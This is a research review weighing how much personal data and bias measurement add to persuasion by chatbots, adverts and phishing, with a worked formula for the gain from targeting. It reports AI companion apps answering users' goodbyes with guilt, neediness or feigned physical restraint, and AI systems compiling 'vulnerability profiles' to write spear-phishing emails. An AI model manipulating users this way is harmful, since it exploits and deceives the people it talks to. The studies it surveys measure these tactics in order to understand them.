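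The 81.2% figure overstates the gain from targeting because it also includes the advantage of using GPT-4. Dividing the odds ratio for GPT-4 with personal data (1.812) by the ratio without them (1.219) gives about 1.487, so personal data raised the odds by about 48.7%.

The original paper described this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04). But in *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected a calculation error, which raised the p-value to 0.07. The corrected confidence interval runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. They now write that this comparison alone can't establish that personalisation made GPT-4 more persuasive.

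The interval is wide because only about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4. Its width implies that personal data would have to raise the odds by about 84% for an experiment of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Personal data may therefore have helped GPT-4 a great deal or hardly at all.

### Do the two experiments disagree?

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) contrasts GPT-4's success against human debaters with large studies that found little benefit from personalisation. Both results can be true, because GPT-4 can beat human debaters by a wide margin even if personal data add little to its performance.

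The estimates for personal data alone are also compatible. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, a gain of 0.43 points would raise the odds of greater agreement by about 3%, which is well inside the interval that Salvi and colleagues found.

Personalisation may still have worked better in the debates because GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage. That left room for few arguments, and knowing something about the person could have helped it choose them. A model that can make 25 claims is likely to include one that suits the person even without personal data. Salvi and colleagues found no clear difference in style between the arguments GPT-4 wrote with and without personal data, so any benefit probably came from what it argued rather than how it wrote.

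The researchers also assigned sides in the debates at random, so some people argued against their own views while their opponent defended what they already believed. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, people tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue. Some of the apparent persuasion may therefore have come from people resisting the effects of their own arguments, which wouldn't happen in an ordinary chat with a sales assistant.

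The data also differed. The debaters had six demographic facts, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models people's own explanations of their views, which should have been more useful. If richer data always helped more, personalisation should have added more in Hackenburg and colleagues' larger experiment, but the estimate from the debates is too uncertain to show whether it did.

Other researchers have misread the result. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a "consensus on the decisive role of personalization" and reports the 81.2% as an advantage over a persuader without personal data. Partly for this reason, everyone in its experiment read personalised text except the control group, who read neutral text. The experiment therefore can't show whether personalisation helped.

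*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes four experiments on political persuasion by Lin and colleagues. In the first three, everyone talked to a chatbot that knew their political preferences, so there was no comparison group. When the researchers analysed the conversations afterwards, personalisation seemed to be the most effective strategy. But in the fourth experiment, some people talked to a chatbot that didn't personalise its answers, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

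### Can a conversation replace a profile?

One objection to all of these comparisons is that the chatbots without profiles were personalised too, because they could read what people wrote. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she opposes a new road because her son has asthma. Her message gives more information about her view of the road than her age, education and political party could, so a profile would add little.

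The 0.43-point figure measures only what the data added to conversations in which the chatbot could already adapt, so it probably doesn't capture the full value of knowing about a person.

Comparing conversations with written messages gives a rough idea of how much adaptation could add. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. But conversations also contain more claims and hold people's attention for longer, so adaptation may explain only part of these gains.

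The advantage of conversation over a written message also seems to fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people a month later, the effect of talking to GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the effect of reading its message from about 6 points to 3.0. A short text that was the same for everybody could apparently have achieved most of the effect that remained.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear advantage for conversation over messages, even immediately afterwards. Its two experiments, with about 1,800 participants each, compared four approaches: a generic message, a customised message, a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued against the participant's view, and a "motivational interview" in which it encouraged participants to find their own reasons to change their minds. The researchers had expected the interview to work best and the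 generic message to work worst, but all four approaches had similar effects.

These experiments could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more, so they would probably have missed a gain of 0.43 points from customising a message, but they should have detected a gain of 2.9 points from conversation. It isn't clear why they didn't. They covered only immigration and the role of teachers' personal views in schools, both divisive issues in the United States, and the AI always argued against the person's existing opinion. The British experiments covered hundreds of issues, and people may have held weaker views on many of them.

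Motivational interviews depend heavily on what the other person says, so they should have worked much better than a generic message if chatbots influenced people mainly by adapting to them. The poor results for deep canvassing in the British experiments also suggest that adaptation is not the main source of influence. A chatbot that spends its turns asking questions may learn more about the person, but it has fewer turns left to make its case.

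People may also reveal very little when they talk to a persuasive chatbot. In an experiment reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), the median participant typed 68 words and the chatbot typed 614. Someone can state an opinion and a reason for it in 68 words, but the chatbot would learn little about her habits of reasoning.

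To measure adaptation properly, researchers could compare a chatbot that responds to what people write with one that makes equally good arguments in a fixed order. Even if the responsive chatbot were more persuasive, that wouldn't show it had exploited anyone's individual biases. A chatbot that answers the mother's worry about asthma with facts about air pollution is responding to her reasons. It could give the same answer to any parent with that worry, however prone they were to anchoring or loss aversion.

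### When a chatbot shows what it knows

Personal details can even make a chatbot less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people in the UK to imagine a city planning to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but it told about half of the participants that it would tailor its explanations to their background, then used analogies from their job, studies or hobbies.

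Personal references made the assistant less persuasive when its tone was neutral. People's confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less on a scale from 0 to 100 than it did when the neutral assistant made no personal references (margin of error about 0.5 to 13.5 points). Personal references seemed to make a warm assistant, which praised people's questions and used emojis, about 4 points more persuasive, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Even with personal references, the warm assistant was no more persuasive than the neutral assistant without them.

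Yazan and colleagues suggest that tailoring and praise may have made people suspect that the assistant was trying to persuade them. The personal references also made its answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget, which may have diluted the arguments. There is no direct evidence yet for either explanation.

People's decisions varied less than their confidence did. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, with no detectable difference between the four assistants. The assistants could therefore influence people without using personal details.

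This experiment tested a crude form of personalisation. A chatbot that used a profile to choose its arguments without mentioning it might do better than one that told someone it would explain flood barriers through their love of baking. Poor results from one method don't show that personalisation can't work, as Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) acknowledged in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* about their own experiment with written messages.

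### Assistants that remember

Many people talk to the same assistant for months, and it may keep notes on what they say. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested a short version of this at Google DeepMind. For five days in a row, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for advice about relationships. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the user's earlier conversations, another received a summary of the user's answers to a long questionnaire about their life and personality, and a third had no personal information.

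People noticed the personalisation, but it changed little else. Over the week, they came to see their chatbot as more competent, more useful and closer to them, whichever of the three they used, and neither kind of personal data strengthened this trend. On the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to follow its advice than people with the ordinary one, though the gap narrowed over the following days. The instructions telling both personalised chatbots to tailor their answers may have caused the gap. The chatbot's memory can't have caused it, since there had been no earlier conversations.

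At the end of the week, people had to come up with new uses for a household object, with suggestions from the AI. Those whose chatbot had a memory were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions, but they accepted slightly more of the plausible ones (by 0.17 standard deviations). This difference may be a fluke, because the analysis was exploratory and didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

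As the days passed, people also seemed to share more about themselves with the chatbot that had a memory. If this finding holds, a company could gain more personal data by giving its chatbot a memory, even if the memory adds little to the chatbot's influence at first.

The chatbots in this study were meant to be helpful, so the results don't show how much memory would help a chatbot designed to sell something or change someone's vote. Five conversations are also a small fraction of what some assistants store. A fairer test of long-term memory would compare persuasive chatbots with and without access to months of a person's real conversations.

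### Are newer chatbots more persuasive?

Older language models were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI and human persuaders differed by only 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The newest model in these studies was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only one of the 12 comparisons, from the debates with GPT-4, involved a personalised AI.

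Later models have done better. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues compared four chatbots with a campaign video that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. (These are changes in the share of supporters, so they aren't comparable with average movements on a scale from 0 to 100.) A second experiment that November tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against stronger human opponents, including four world champions in competitive debating, and found that the AI was more persuasive.

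Chen and colleagues also found that telling models to use facts and evidence made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made OpenAI's models considerably less so. With GPT-4.1, for example, the effect fell from 17.1 points with a plain instruction to 12.7. Someone could therefore make a chatbot a good deal more persuasive by testing different instructions on the model they planned to use, without collecting any data about individuals.

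These newer results show that the total effect of talking to a chatbot has grown. Chen and colleagues didn't compare chatbots with and without profiles, so we can't tell whether the gain from targeting has grown too. A profile may add less to a more capable model, because the model can infer more from the few words a person types.

### Choosing whom to talk to

Personal data might still help a campaign decide whom to approach. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations moved people who initially disagreed with the AI's position by an average of 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 points across all participants. A campaign that could afford only 1,000 conversations would therefore shift opinion more by talking to opponents, if they were willing to talk. The measured gain of 0.43 points from personalisation doesn't include this benefit, because the researchers didn't use personal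 data to choose whom the AI talked to.

But a campaign needs only a person's current opinion to do this, and it could find that out by asking. The benefit also shrinks as conversations become cheaper, because a campaign that can afford to talk to everybody doesn't have to choose whom to approach. Getting people to talk may be harder. The volunteers in these experiments were paid to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long political discussion with a chatbot. A profile could help a campaign find an opening line that makes someone reply, but these experiments can't measure that because everyone in them had already agreed to talk.

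## How much would better measurement of biases add to persuasion?

The experiments on personalised adverts and chatbots used people's personalities, politics or backgrounds, so they can't show how much an accurate test of biases would add. A simple model gives a rough estimate by combining the reliability of bias scores with how differently people respond to messages. Some of its inputs are guesses, but it can still show which inputs matter most.

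### A formula for the targeting gain

Suppose the coat shop can send each customer either message A or message B, and A works at least as well on average. For any one customer, let D be her chance of buying after message A minus her chance after message B, in percentage points. The targeting gain depends on four numbers:

- d is the average of D across all customers. If d is zero, the two messages work equally well overall.
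- s is the standard deviation of D. If s is zero, A has the same advantage with everyone, and the shop has nobody to target.
- q is the reliability of the shop's bias scores.
- k is the correlation between a customer's true bias and her D. If k is zero, knowing her bias doesn't help the shop choose a message.

A score with reliability q has a correlation of √q with the true bias. If the errors in the scores are unrelated to D, the correlation between a customer's score and her D is:

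r = k × √q

If everything follows a bell curve, the gain over sending everyone message A is:

targeting gain = r s × φ(d ÷ (r s)) − d × Φ(−d ÷ (r s))

φ(z) is the height at z of the standard bell curve, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Φ(z) is the share of the area under that curve to the left of z. At z = 0, φ is about 0.40 and Φ is 0.50.

The formula can be derived by supposing that the shop uses each customer's score to predict her D. The predictions average d, but their standard deviation is only r × s, because predictions from imperfect scores have to stay closer to the average. The shop sends message A unless the prediction is negative. Switching a customer with a predicted D of −1 to message B gains 1 point on average, while customers with positive predictions get A anyway and add no gain. The targeting gain is therefore the average size of the negative predictions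 across all customers, counting everyone else as zero.

Each prediction equals d + r s × z, where z follows the standard bell curve. It is negative when z is below −d ÷ (r s), which happens for a share Φ(−d ÷ (r s)) of customers. The shop loses A's average advantage of d on each customer it switches, which gives the part of the formula after the minus sign, and gains −r s × z. The average of −z over these customers, again counting everyone else as zero, equals the height of the curve at the cut-off, which gives the part before the minus sign. Engineers use the same formula to choose which design to test next, and *On a New Improvement-Based Acquisition Function for Bayesian Optimization* (2018) sets out the algebra.

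When the two messages are equally good on average, d is zero and the formula shrinks to about 0.4 × r × s.

### What the formula implies

In the coat example, the "was" price produces a gain of 6 points for half of the customers and a loss of 2 for the rest. These effects have an average of 2 points and a standard deviation of 4, so 4 is a convenient value for s.

Suppose the correlation k is 0.5. The pooled anchoring experiments suggest that this is a reasonable guess. They imply that a perfect measure of someone's general susceptibility to anchors would correlate at about 0.37 with her answer to one new question, and that figure is lowered by the luck in her answer.

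The table shows the targeting gain in percentage points. The reliabilities of 0.33 and 0.80 match Stango and Zinman's average correlations before and after correction for measurement error. A seller could reach 0.80 only with much better tests.

| Reliability of the bias scores | Messages equally good on average | A better by 0.5 points | A better by 1 point | A better by 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
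| 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

Poor measurement reduces the gain from targeting but doesn't eliminate it. When the messages are equally good, the gain is proportional to the square root of the scores' reliability, so raising reliability from 0.33 to 0.80, a 2.4-fold increase, makes the gain only about 1.6 times as large.

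Targeting adds much less when the shop already has a good generic message. If message A is better on average by 2 percentage points, as in the coat example, a shop using bias scores with a reliability of 0.33 would sell about one more coat per 5,000 customers than if it sent everyone message A. It would switch only about 4% of customers to message B, and the switch would raise their chance of buying by about half a percentage point on average.

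The profile that was right only 70% of the time did worse than no profile because the assistant acted on every guess. Here, the shop ignores a customer's score unless it is extreme enough to outweigh A's average advantage. The scores therefore can't leave the shop worse off, apart from the cost of collecting them, but they may add almost nothing.

True variation in how people respond matters at least as much as measurement. If A is better by 2 points on average and the reliability is 0.33, doubling s from 4 to 8 raises the gain from 0.02 to 0.24 points. Improving the reliability to 0.80 instead raises the gain to only 0.12 points. Doubling k has the same effect as doubling s, so a seller might do better to find a bias more closely related to how people respond to its messages than to measure the same bias more precisely.

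Having more messages also helps. With ten equally good messages whose effects on a person are unrelated to one another, a reliability of 0.33 gives a gain of about 1.25 points. If D still has a standard deviation of 4 for any two messages, each message's effect has a standard deviation of 4 ÷ √2, or about 2.8. The part of that effect the shop can predict has a standard deviation of about 0.81. The highest of ten independent predictions is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 1.25 points.

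But one bias score can't predict ten unrelated responses this well, so the shop would need a separate score for each message. The ten messages are also unlikely to be equally good, so the shop could send everyone the best one instead.

### How much do people's responses vary?

Evidence from political advertising suggests that 4 points may be too high for s. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments on 49 adverts from the 2016 US presidential campaign, with 34,000 people. Watching an advert changed people's voting intentions by 0.7 points on average, and the true effects had a standard deviation of about 2 points across experiments. Splitting viewers by party and by whether they lived in a battleground state left the standard deviation at about 2 points. Democrats did respond more strongly to pro-Democratic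 adverts than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans showed no similar pattern.

Coppock and colleagues concluded that the effectiveness of adverts "does not vary greatly from person to person". But they compared group averages, and people within a group can still differ greatly. They also didn't measure personality or moral values, because they had spent their budget on many short surveys.

Their figure of 2 points also isn't an estimate of s, because it describes how much the effect of a single advert varies. To get s, we need to know whether the people who respond strongly to one advert also respond strongly to another. If each advert's effect has a standard deviation of σ across people, and a person's responses to two adverts have a correlation of c, then:

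s = σ × √(2 × (1 − c))

If σ were 2 points and responses were unrelated, s would be about 2.8. If responses had a correlation of 0.5, s would be 2, which would halve the gain of 0.46 points. If the correlation were 1, some people would be easier to persuade than others, but the same advert would be best for everyone.

Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, reanalysed data from an experiment on adverts matched to personality. People differed a great deal in how persuasive they found the adverts in general. The differences between adverts were smaller, and the effect of matching them to personality was the smallest. This suggests that much of the variation can't help a campaign choose between messages, although some people may just rate everything highly.

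It is also difficult to predict who is easy to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models' influence on people varied with their interest in politics, how widely they followed the news, how much they trusted the models, how familiar they were with them, and how neutral they believed them to be. None of the five made a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Theories about which arguments suit which groups haven't predicted persuasion much better. Hewitt (2022), in *What's at stake in political messaging?*, tested messages written to appeal to the values of particular groups and found that the expected differences were "at best unreliable".

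Other experiments suggest that people's responses vary more. In their experiment with science fiction novels, Kaptein and Eckles estimated that calling a book popular had a negative effect on 41% of students. If the true effects followed a bell curve with 41% below zero, the standard deviation would be more than four times the average effect. But the researchers thought 41% was probably too high. Only 13% of students had effects clearly below zero, and if that were the true share, the standard deviation would be slightly smaller than the average effect.

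Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, showed people one of five adverts against Joe Biden, then trained a model to predict which advert would work best on each person. Among 586 voters who supported neither party, targeted adverts worked 8.7 points better than adverts chosen at random. Among partisans, there was hardly any difference. If the five adverts were equally good on average, a gain of 8.7 points would require s to be more than 10, even with perfect predictions. But part of the gain could have come from sending many people the advert that worked best overall.

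Researchers could look for individual differences without measuring anyone's biases. *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* explains how this works in medicine. If a drug helps everyone equally, patients' scores should be as spread out in the treated group as in the placebo group. A large difference in spread would suggest that the drug helps some people more than others.

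Detecting differences in how people respond to a persuasive message by comparing the spread of attitudes in two groups would take a very large experiment. Suppose attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the message's effect has a standard deviation of 4 points between people, unrelated to their original attitudes. The message would increase the standard deviation of attitudes only from 25 to about 25.3, and researchers would need about 49,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. Even then, the extra spread could have another cause, such as more people dropping out of one group, as *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* warns. Kaptein and Eckles used a more direct method, testing the same people repeatedly with different messages.

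Because the formula assumes a bell curve, it would underestimate the gain from finding a small minority who respond very differently from everyone else.

### Testing messages instead of people

A campaign can also improve its results by finding a better generic message. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 adverts on more than 500,000 people. The first two columns of figures in the table come from that paper's results. The other two are calculations that assume bell curves, and the last also assumes that the campaign's tests always identify the best advert.

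| Elections | Average effect of an advert (points) | Standard deviation between adverts | Average gap between two adverts | Advantage of the best of ten over the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, mostly Congress and state offices | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 2020, Congress and state offices | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Two adverts are therefore rarely equally good, and a gap of even half a point between them would cut the gain from targeting to about 0.25 points, down from 0.46. In the 2018 elections, choosing the best of ten adverts would have gained far more than targeting does in the worked example. In the presidential election, the two gains would have been about the same, but the campaign could have found its best advert without collecting a bias score for every voter.

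Hewitt and colleagues found that features such as a positive tone, an emotional appeal or a politician as the speaker didn't reliably predict which adverts would work, so campaigns have to test their adverts. In their simulations of a Senate race, a campaign got the most votes by spending about 10% to 13% of its media budget on experiments. They assumed producing an advert cost $15,000 and testing it cost $2.50 per participant. AI should make it cheaper to write and produce many versions, which would make testing even more worthwhile.

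### Half a point across ten million people

A gain of 0.46 percentage points across ten million people is 46,000 extra buyers or voters. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* argues that AI makes this kind of scale possible by automating the work. (The same calculation wouldn't work for the 0.43 points that personal data added in the British chatbot experiments, which were points on an agreement scale.)

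But the gain of 46,000 people depends on the two messages being equally good. If one is better by 2 points, the gain falls to about 1,900. The seller also needs a bias score for each of the ten million people, and Stango and Zinman got their scores from an hour-long survey.

Scale multiplies the effects of generic persuasion too. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. Across ten million people, the same effect would add 1.28 million signatures, about 28 times the gain from targeting. The paper also reports that the conversations that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. A seller who wants to use bias scores therefore has to learn how the scores relate to what people do, because knowing how they relate to opinions may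 not help.

Multiplying a survey result by a whole population would make both totals unrealistic. Hewitt and colleagues expected adverts to have much smaller effects outside surveys. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a field experiment with adverts that people saw more than 1.1 million times, and found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share. Aggarwal et al. (2023) concluded that even large digital campaigns probably have modest effects on which side's supporters turn out to vote. If every effect in the worked example were a tenth as large in real life, s would fall to 0.4 points and the gain from targeting to about 4,600 people.

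Reaching people also costs money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that persuading a voter would cost a campaign $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with traditional methods. Those figures include the cost of getting voters to see the messages, which the researchers considered the main obstacle to using chatbots on a large scale.

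But the 46,000 comes from sending each person only one message. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck also measured the effect of only one extra advert, and noted that small effects could add up over a campaign. A shop that emails its customers every week could benefit from the same bias scores 52 times a year, though the benefit would probably shrink as customers got used to its tactics.

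## Are moods, habits and personal facts easier to exploit than biases?

A seller without useful bias scores may still know that a customer is upset, gambles every weekend or works in a hospital. People reveal these things in what they write, buy and post, so the seller doesn't have to infer them from dozens of small choices. The seller still profits from this knowledge only if a message tailored to it works better than the best generic one.

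### Teenagers' moods on Facebook

A seller can exploit a short-lived mood, but only by catching it in time. In May 2017, The Australian reported on a confidential Facebook document that seemed to describe this kind of targeting. According to IBTimes UK's *Facebook targeting 'insecure' children and young people, leaked secret document reveals*, the 23-page document claimed Facebook could monitor posts and pictures in real time to detect when users as young as 14 felt "stressed", "defeated" or "anxious". It also mentioned spotting "moments when young people need a confidence boost".

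Facebook replied in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* that it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state. It said that an Australian researcher had analysed anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used the analysis to target adverts. Facebook admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review.

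Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, contradicted this account eight years later in written answers to a US Senate subcommittee. She wrote that emotional targeting was "widespread throughout my years at Meta" and that the company sold advertisers access to teenagers in a fragile state (Wynn-Williams, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*). Some of the documents she cites are weaker evidence than her testimony. One is a patent application for inferring personality, including emotional stability, which is a trait rather than a mood. Another is a 2016 guide for advertisers on how to "tap into emotions", which they could do without knowing how any particular person felt.

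Neither side gave figures for how accurately Facebook could recognise a mood, or for whether unhappy teenagers bought more. Accuracy matters because bad moments are fairly rare. Suppose unhappiness makes a teenager easier to sell to during 50 of every 1,000 visits to the app. A system that catches 80% of those visits and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 40 visits correctly and 95 wrongly, so about 70% of its alerts would be mistakes. A firm can average a thousand observations to measure a lasting bias, but a mood may pass before the firm has collected ten.

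An advertiser might not need to know any individual teenager's mood. It could use aggregated data to find out when teenagers tend to feel worst and advertise to all of them then, as with the advice to sell beauty products on Monday mornings.

### When a user says goodbye

A goodbye is much easier to detect than a mood because the user announces it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps, which offer simulated friends or partners, respond when someone tries to leave. They first looked at real conversations with three chatbots. Users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of the conversations, and more often in longer ones.

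The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. On five of the apps, the companion's reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative 37% of the time on average, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, while others claimed to need the user or pretended to hold them back physically. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never gave a manipulative reply.

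Each test used a new account or a fresh conversation, so the companion had only a few messages to draw on. The manipulation can't have depended on a long record of the user's weaknesses.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion answered with one of six scripted lines, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

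| Reply to the farewell | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

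A company that picked one of the five manipulative lines at random would get about 60 extra seconds per person. If it tested all five and used the best one on everybody, it would get 98 seconds. That line worked mainly through curiosity and was one of the two that didn't make people want to quit the app significantly more. The company could learn all this without profiling anyone.

Each person received only one line, so the experiment can't show whether a profile would have helped further. For example, someone who ignored the hint of a secret might have stayed for a companion that claimed to need her.

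In another experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of "one more thing" worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. De Freitas and colleagues point out, though, that guilt might work better in a much longer relationship.

The volunteers came from the general population, were paid, and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. So the experiments show that a well-timed message can delay people, but not that lonely people are easier to delay or that the delay does lasting harm.

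*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) calls such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns" and says they exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships. Most people have that impulse, which may be why a scripted line works so well.

Some evidence suggests that people who want company respond differently to AI companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness. But people who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their relationships with other people. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

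### Does a bad moment make people more biased?

Stango and Zinman's surveys offer little support for the idea that distress works by strengthening biases, for example by making an anxious person more loss-averse or a tired one easier to anchor, since people with steadier lives didn't have steadier biases. They do note that researchers have linked poverty, emotions and trauma to changes in how people make decisions.

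Noise in the scores probably doesn't explain this result. Suppose the true correlation over three years was 0.9 for the half of the volunteers with the steadiest lives and 0.7 for the rest. With a reliability of 0.41, the observed correlations would be about 0.37 and 0.29. That gap is too small to detect reliably for a single bias in a survey of 845 people, but it should have been visible in an average across 25 biases.

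The result counts against the idea that lasting changes in circumstances reshape people's biases. However, two surveys three years apart reveal little about the effect of a brief mood, since someone could be desperate one night and still report the same satisfaction with life in 2014 and 2017.

People could also be easier to exploit at a bad moment, even if none of the biases measured in a laboratory change. A lonely person may value company more, a tired one may skip the small print, and someone who can't pay the rent may have no alternative to an expensive loan. A seller looking for such moments would learn more by testing how people respond to an offer at different times than by measuring their loss aversion.

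### A gambler's data

Habits last longer than moods, and reported habits such as smoking were among the most reliable measures of risk-taking. A betting company doesn't have to ask customers about their betting habits, because it records every deposit and bet. But it can be hard for outsiders to establish what a company does with these records, as a long-running British case shows.

After the campaign group Clean Up Gambling complained, Britain's data regulator, the ICO, investigated whether Sky Betting and Gaming was deliberately misusing personal data to target vulnerable gamblers. It found no evidence of deliberate misuse. But according to the ICO's *Action taken against Sky Betting and Gaming for using cookies without consent* (2024), the company unlawfully shared visitors' data with advertising technology firms from 10 January to 3 March 2023, before visitors could accept or reject cookies.

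A self-described problem gambler, known in court as RTM, sued the company separately. SBC News' *Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court* (2026) reports that the High Court ruled in his favour in January 2025, holding that he had not given legally effective consent to the collection of his data. Three Court of Appeal judges overturned that decision in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026) and sent the case back to the High Court.

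According to SCL's *Court of Appeal clarifies consent standard in gambling advertising case*, the appeal judges also held that the High Court judge was not entitled to find that the company had used cookies to send RTM personalised marketing. They said that a company's knowledge of a customer's gambling problem is not relevant to whether the customer consented. The case therefore doesn't establish that the company used RTM's data to exploit his addiction, or that he gambled more because of its marketing.

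That effect is hard to measure because habitual gamblers would often have bet anyway. Suppose that 95 of 100 daily gamblers bet on a given Saturday without a reminder, and 97 bet with one. Among 100 occasional gamblers, 10 bet without a reminder and 16 with one. The 97% response rate makes the reminder look very effective on daily gamblers, but the reminder leads only two more of them to bet, compared with six more occasional gamblers.

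But daily gamblers also tend to lose more. If each daily gambler loses £50 on a Saturday when he bets, and each occasional gambler loses £5, the reminder earns the company £100 from the daily group and £30 from the occasional group. If reminders cost nothing, the company should send them to everyone and ignore its records. If it instead uses an offer that has the same effect but costs 50p per person, it makes £50 on the daily gamblers and loses £20 on the occasional gamblers. It would then profit from targeting the daily gamblers, even though they are harder to influence.

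### Facts that make a lie believable

The strongest evidence that personal targeting makes manipulation more effective comes from phishing, in which criminals send emails to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Spear phishing makes these emails more convincing by using facts about the recipient, such as her job or current project.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent test emails to 101 people recruited around universities, who expected to receive targeted marketing. They randomly split them into four groups of about 25. For one group, an AI system searched the web for information about each person and wrote them a personalized email, and 54% clicked the link. In another, a human could improve the AI's emails, and 56% clicked. In the control group, 12%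 clicked.

The gap between 12% and 54% doesn't isolate the effect of personal details. The control email was ordinary spam that the researchers had made less suspicious so that email programs would stop blocking it, and the personalised emails were probably better written.

The fourth group provides a better comparison. A human expert wrote one email for the whole group, offering a research collaboration, and addressed each recipient by name. 54% of recipients clicked, the same rate as for the emails based on individual research. But with groups this small, the margin of error for the difference is about 27 percentage points either way, so individual research could still have raised the click rate a lot or lowered it. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, gives the same click rates.

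Heiding and colleagues call the AI's notes on each person "vulnerability profiles". The example they print covers the person's interests, work and colleagues, but not how the person reasons.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. AI-written emails based on a web search for each person had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with 3.7% for a generic email written by AI and 4.1% for one written by people.

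But the web search found nothing about nearly half of the employees, and those employees received most of the generic emails. These employees also clicked on generic emails less often than their colleagues did, so the comparison exaggerates the gain. The researchers also sent generic emails to some employees the search did find information about, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Public information about the employee | AI-written personal email | AI-written generic email | Human-written generic email |
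|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Averaged over the first three rows, about 10.4% of people clicked on personal emails and 6.8% on the AI's generic email, so personal details raised clicks by about half rather than tripling them. The margin of error on this gain of 3.6 percentage points is wide, from roughly half a point to just under 7 points, because only about 100 people in each row received each generic email.

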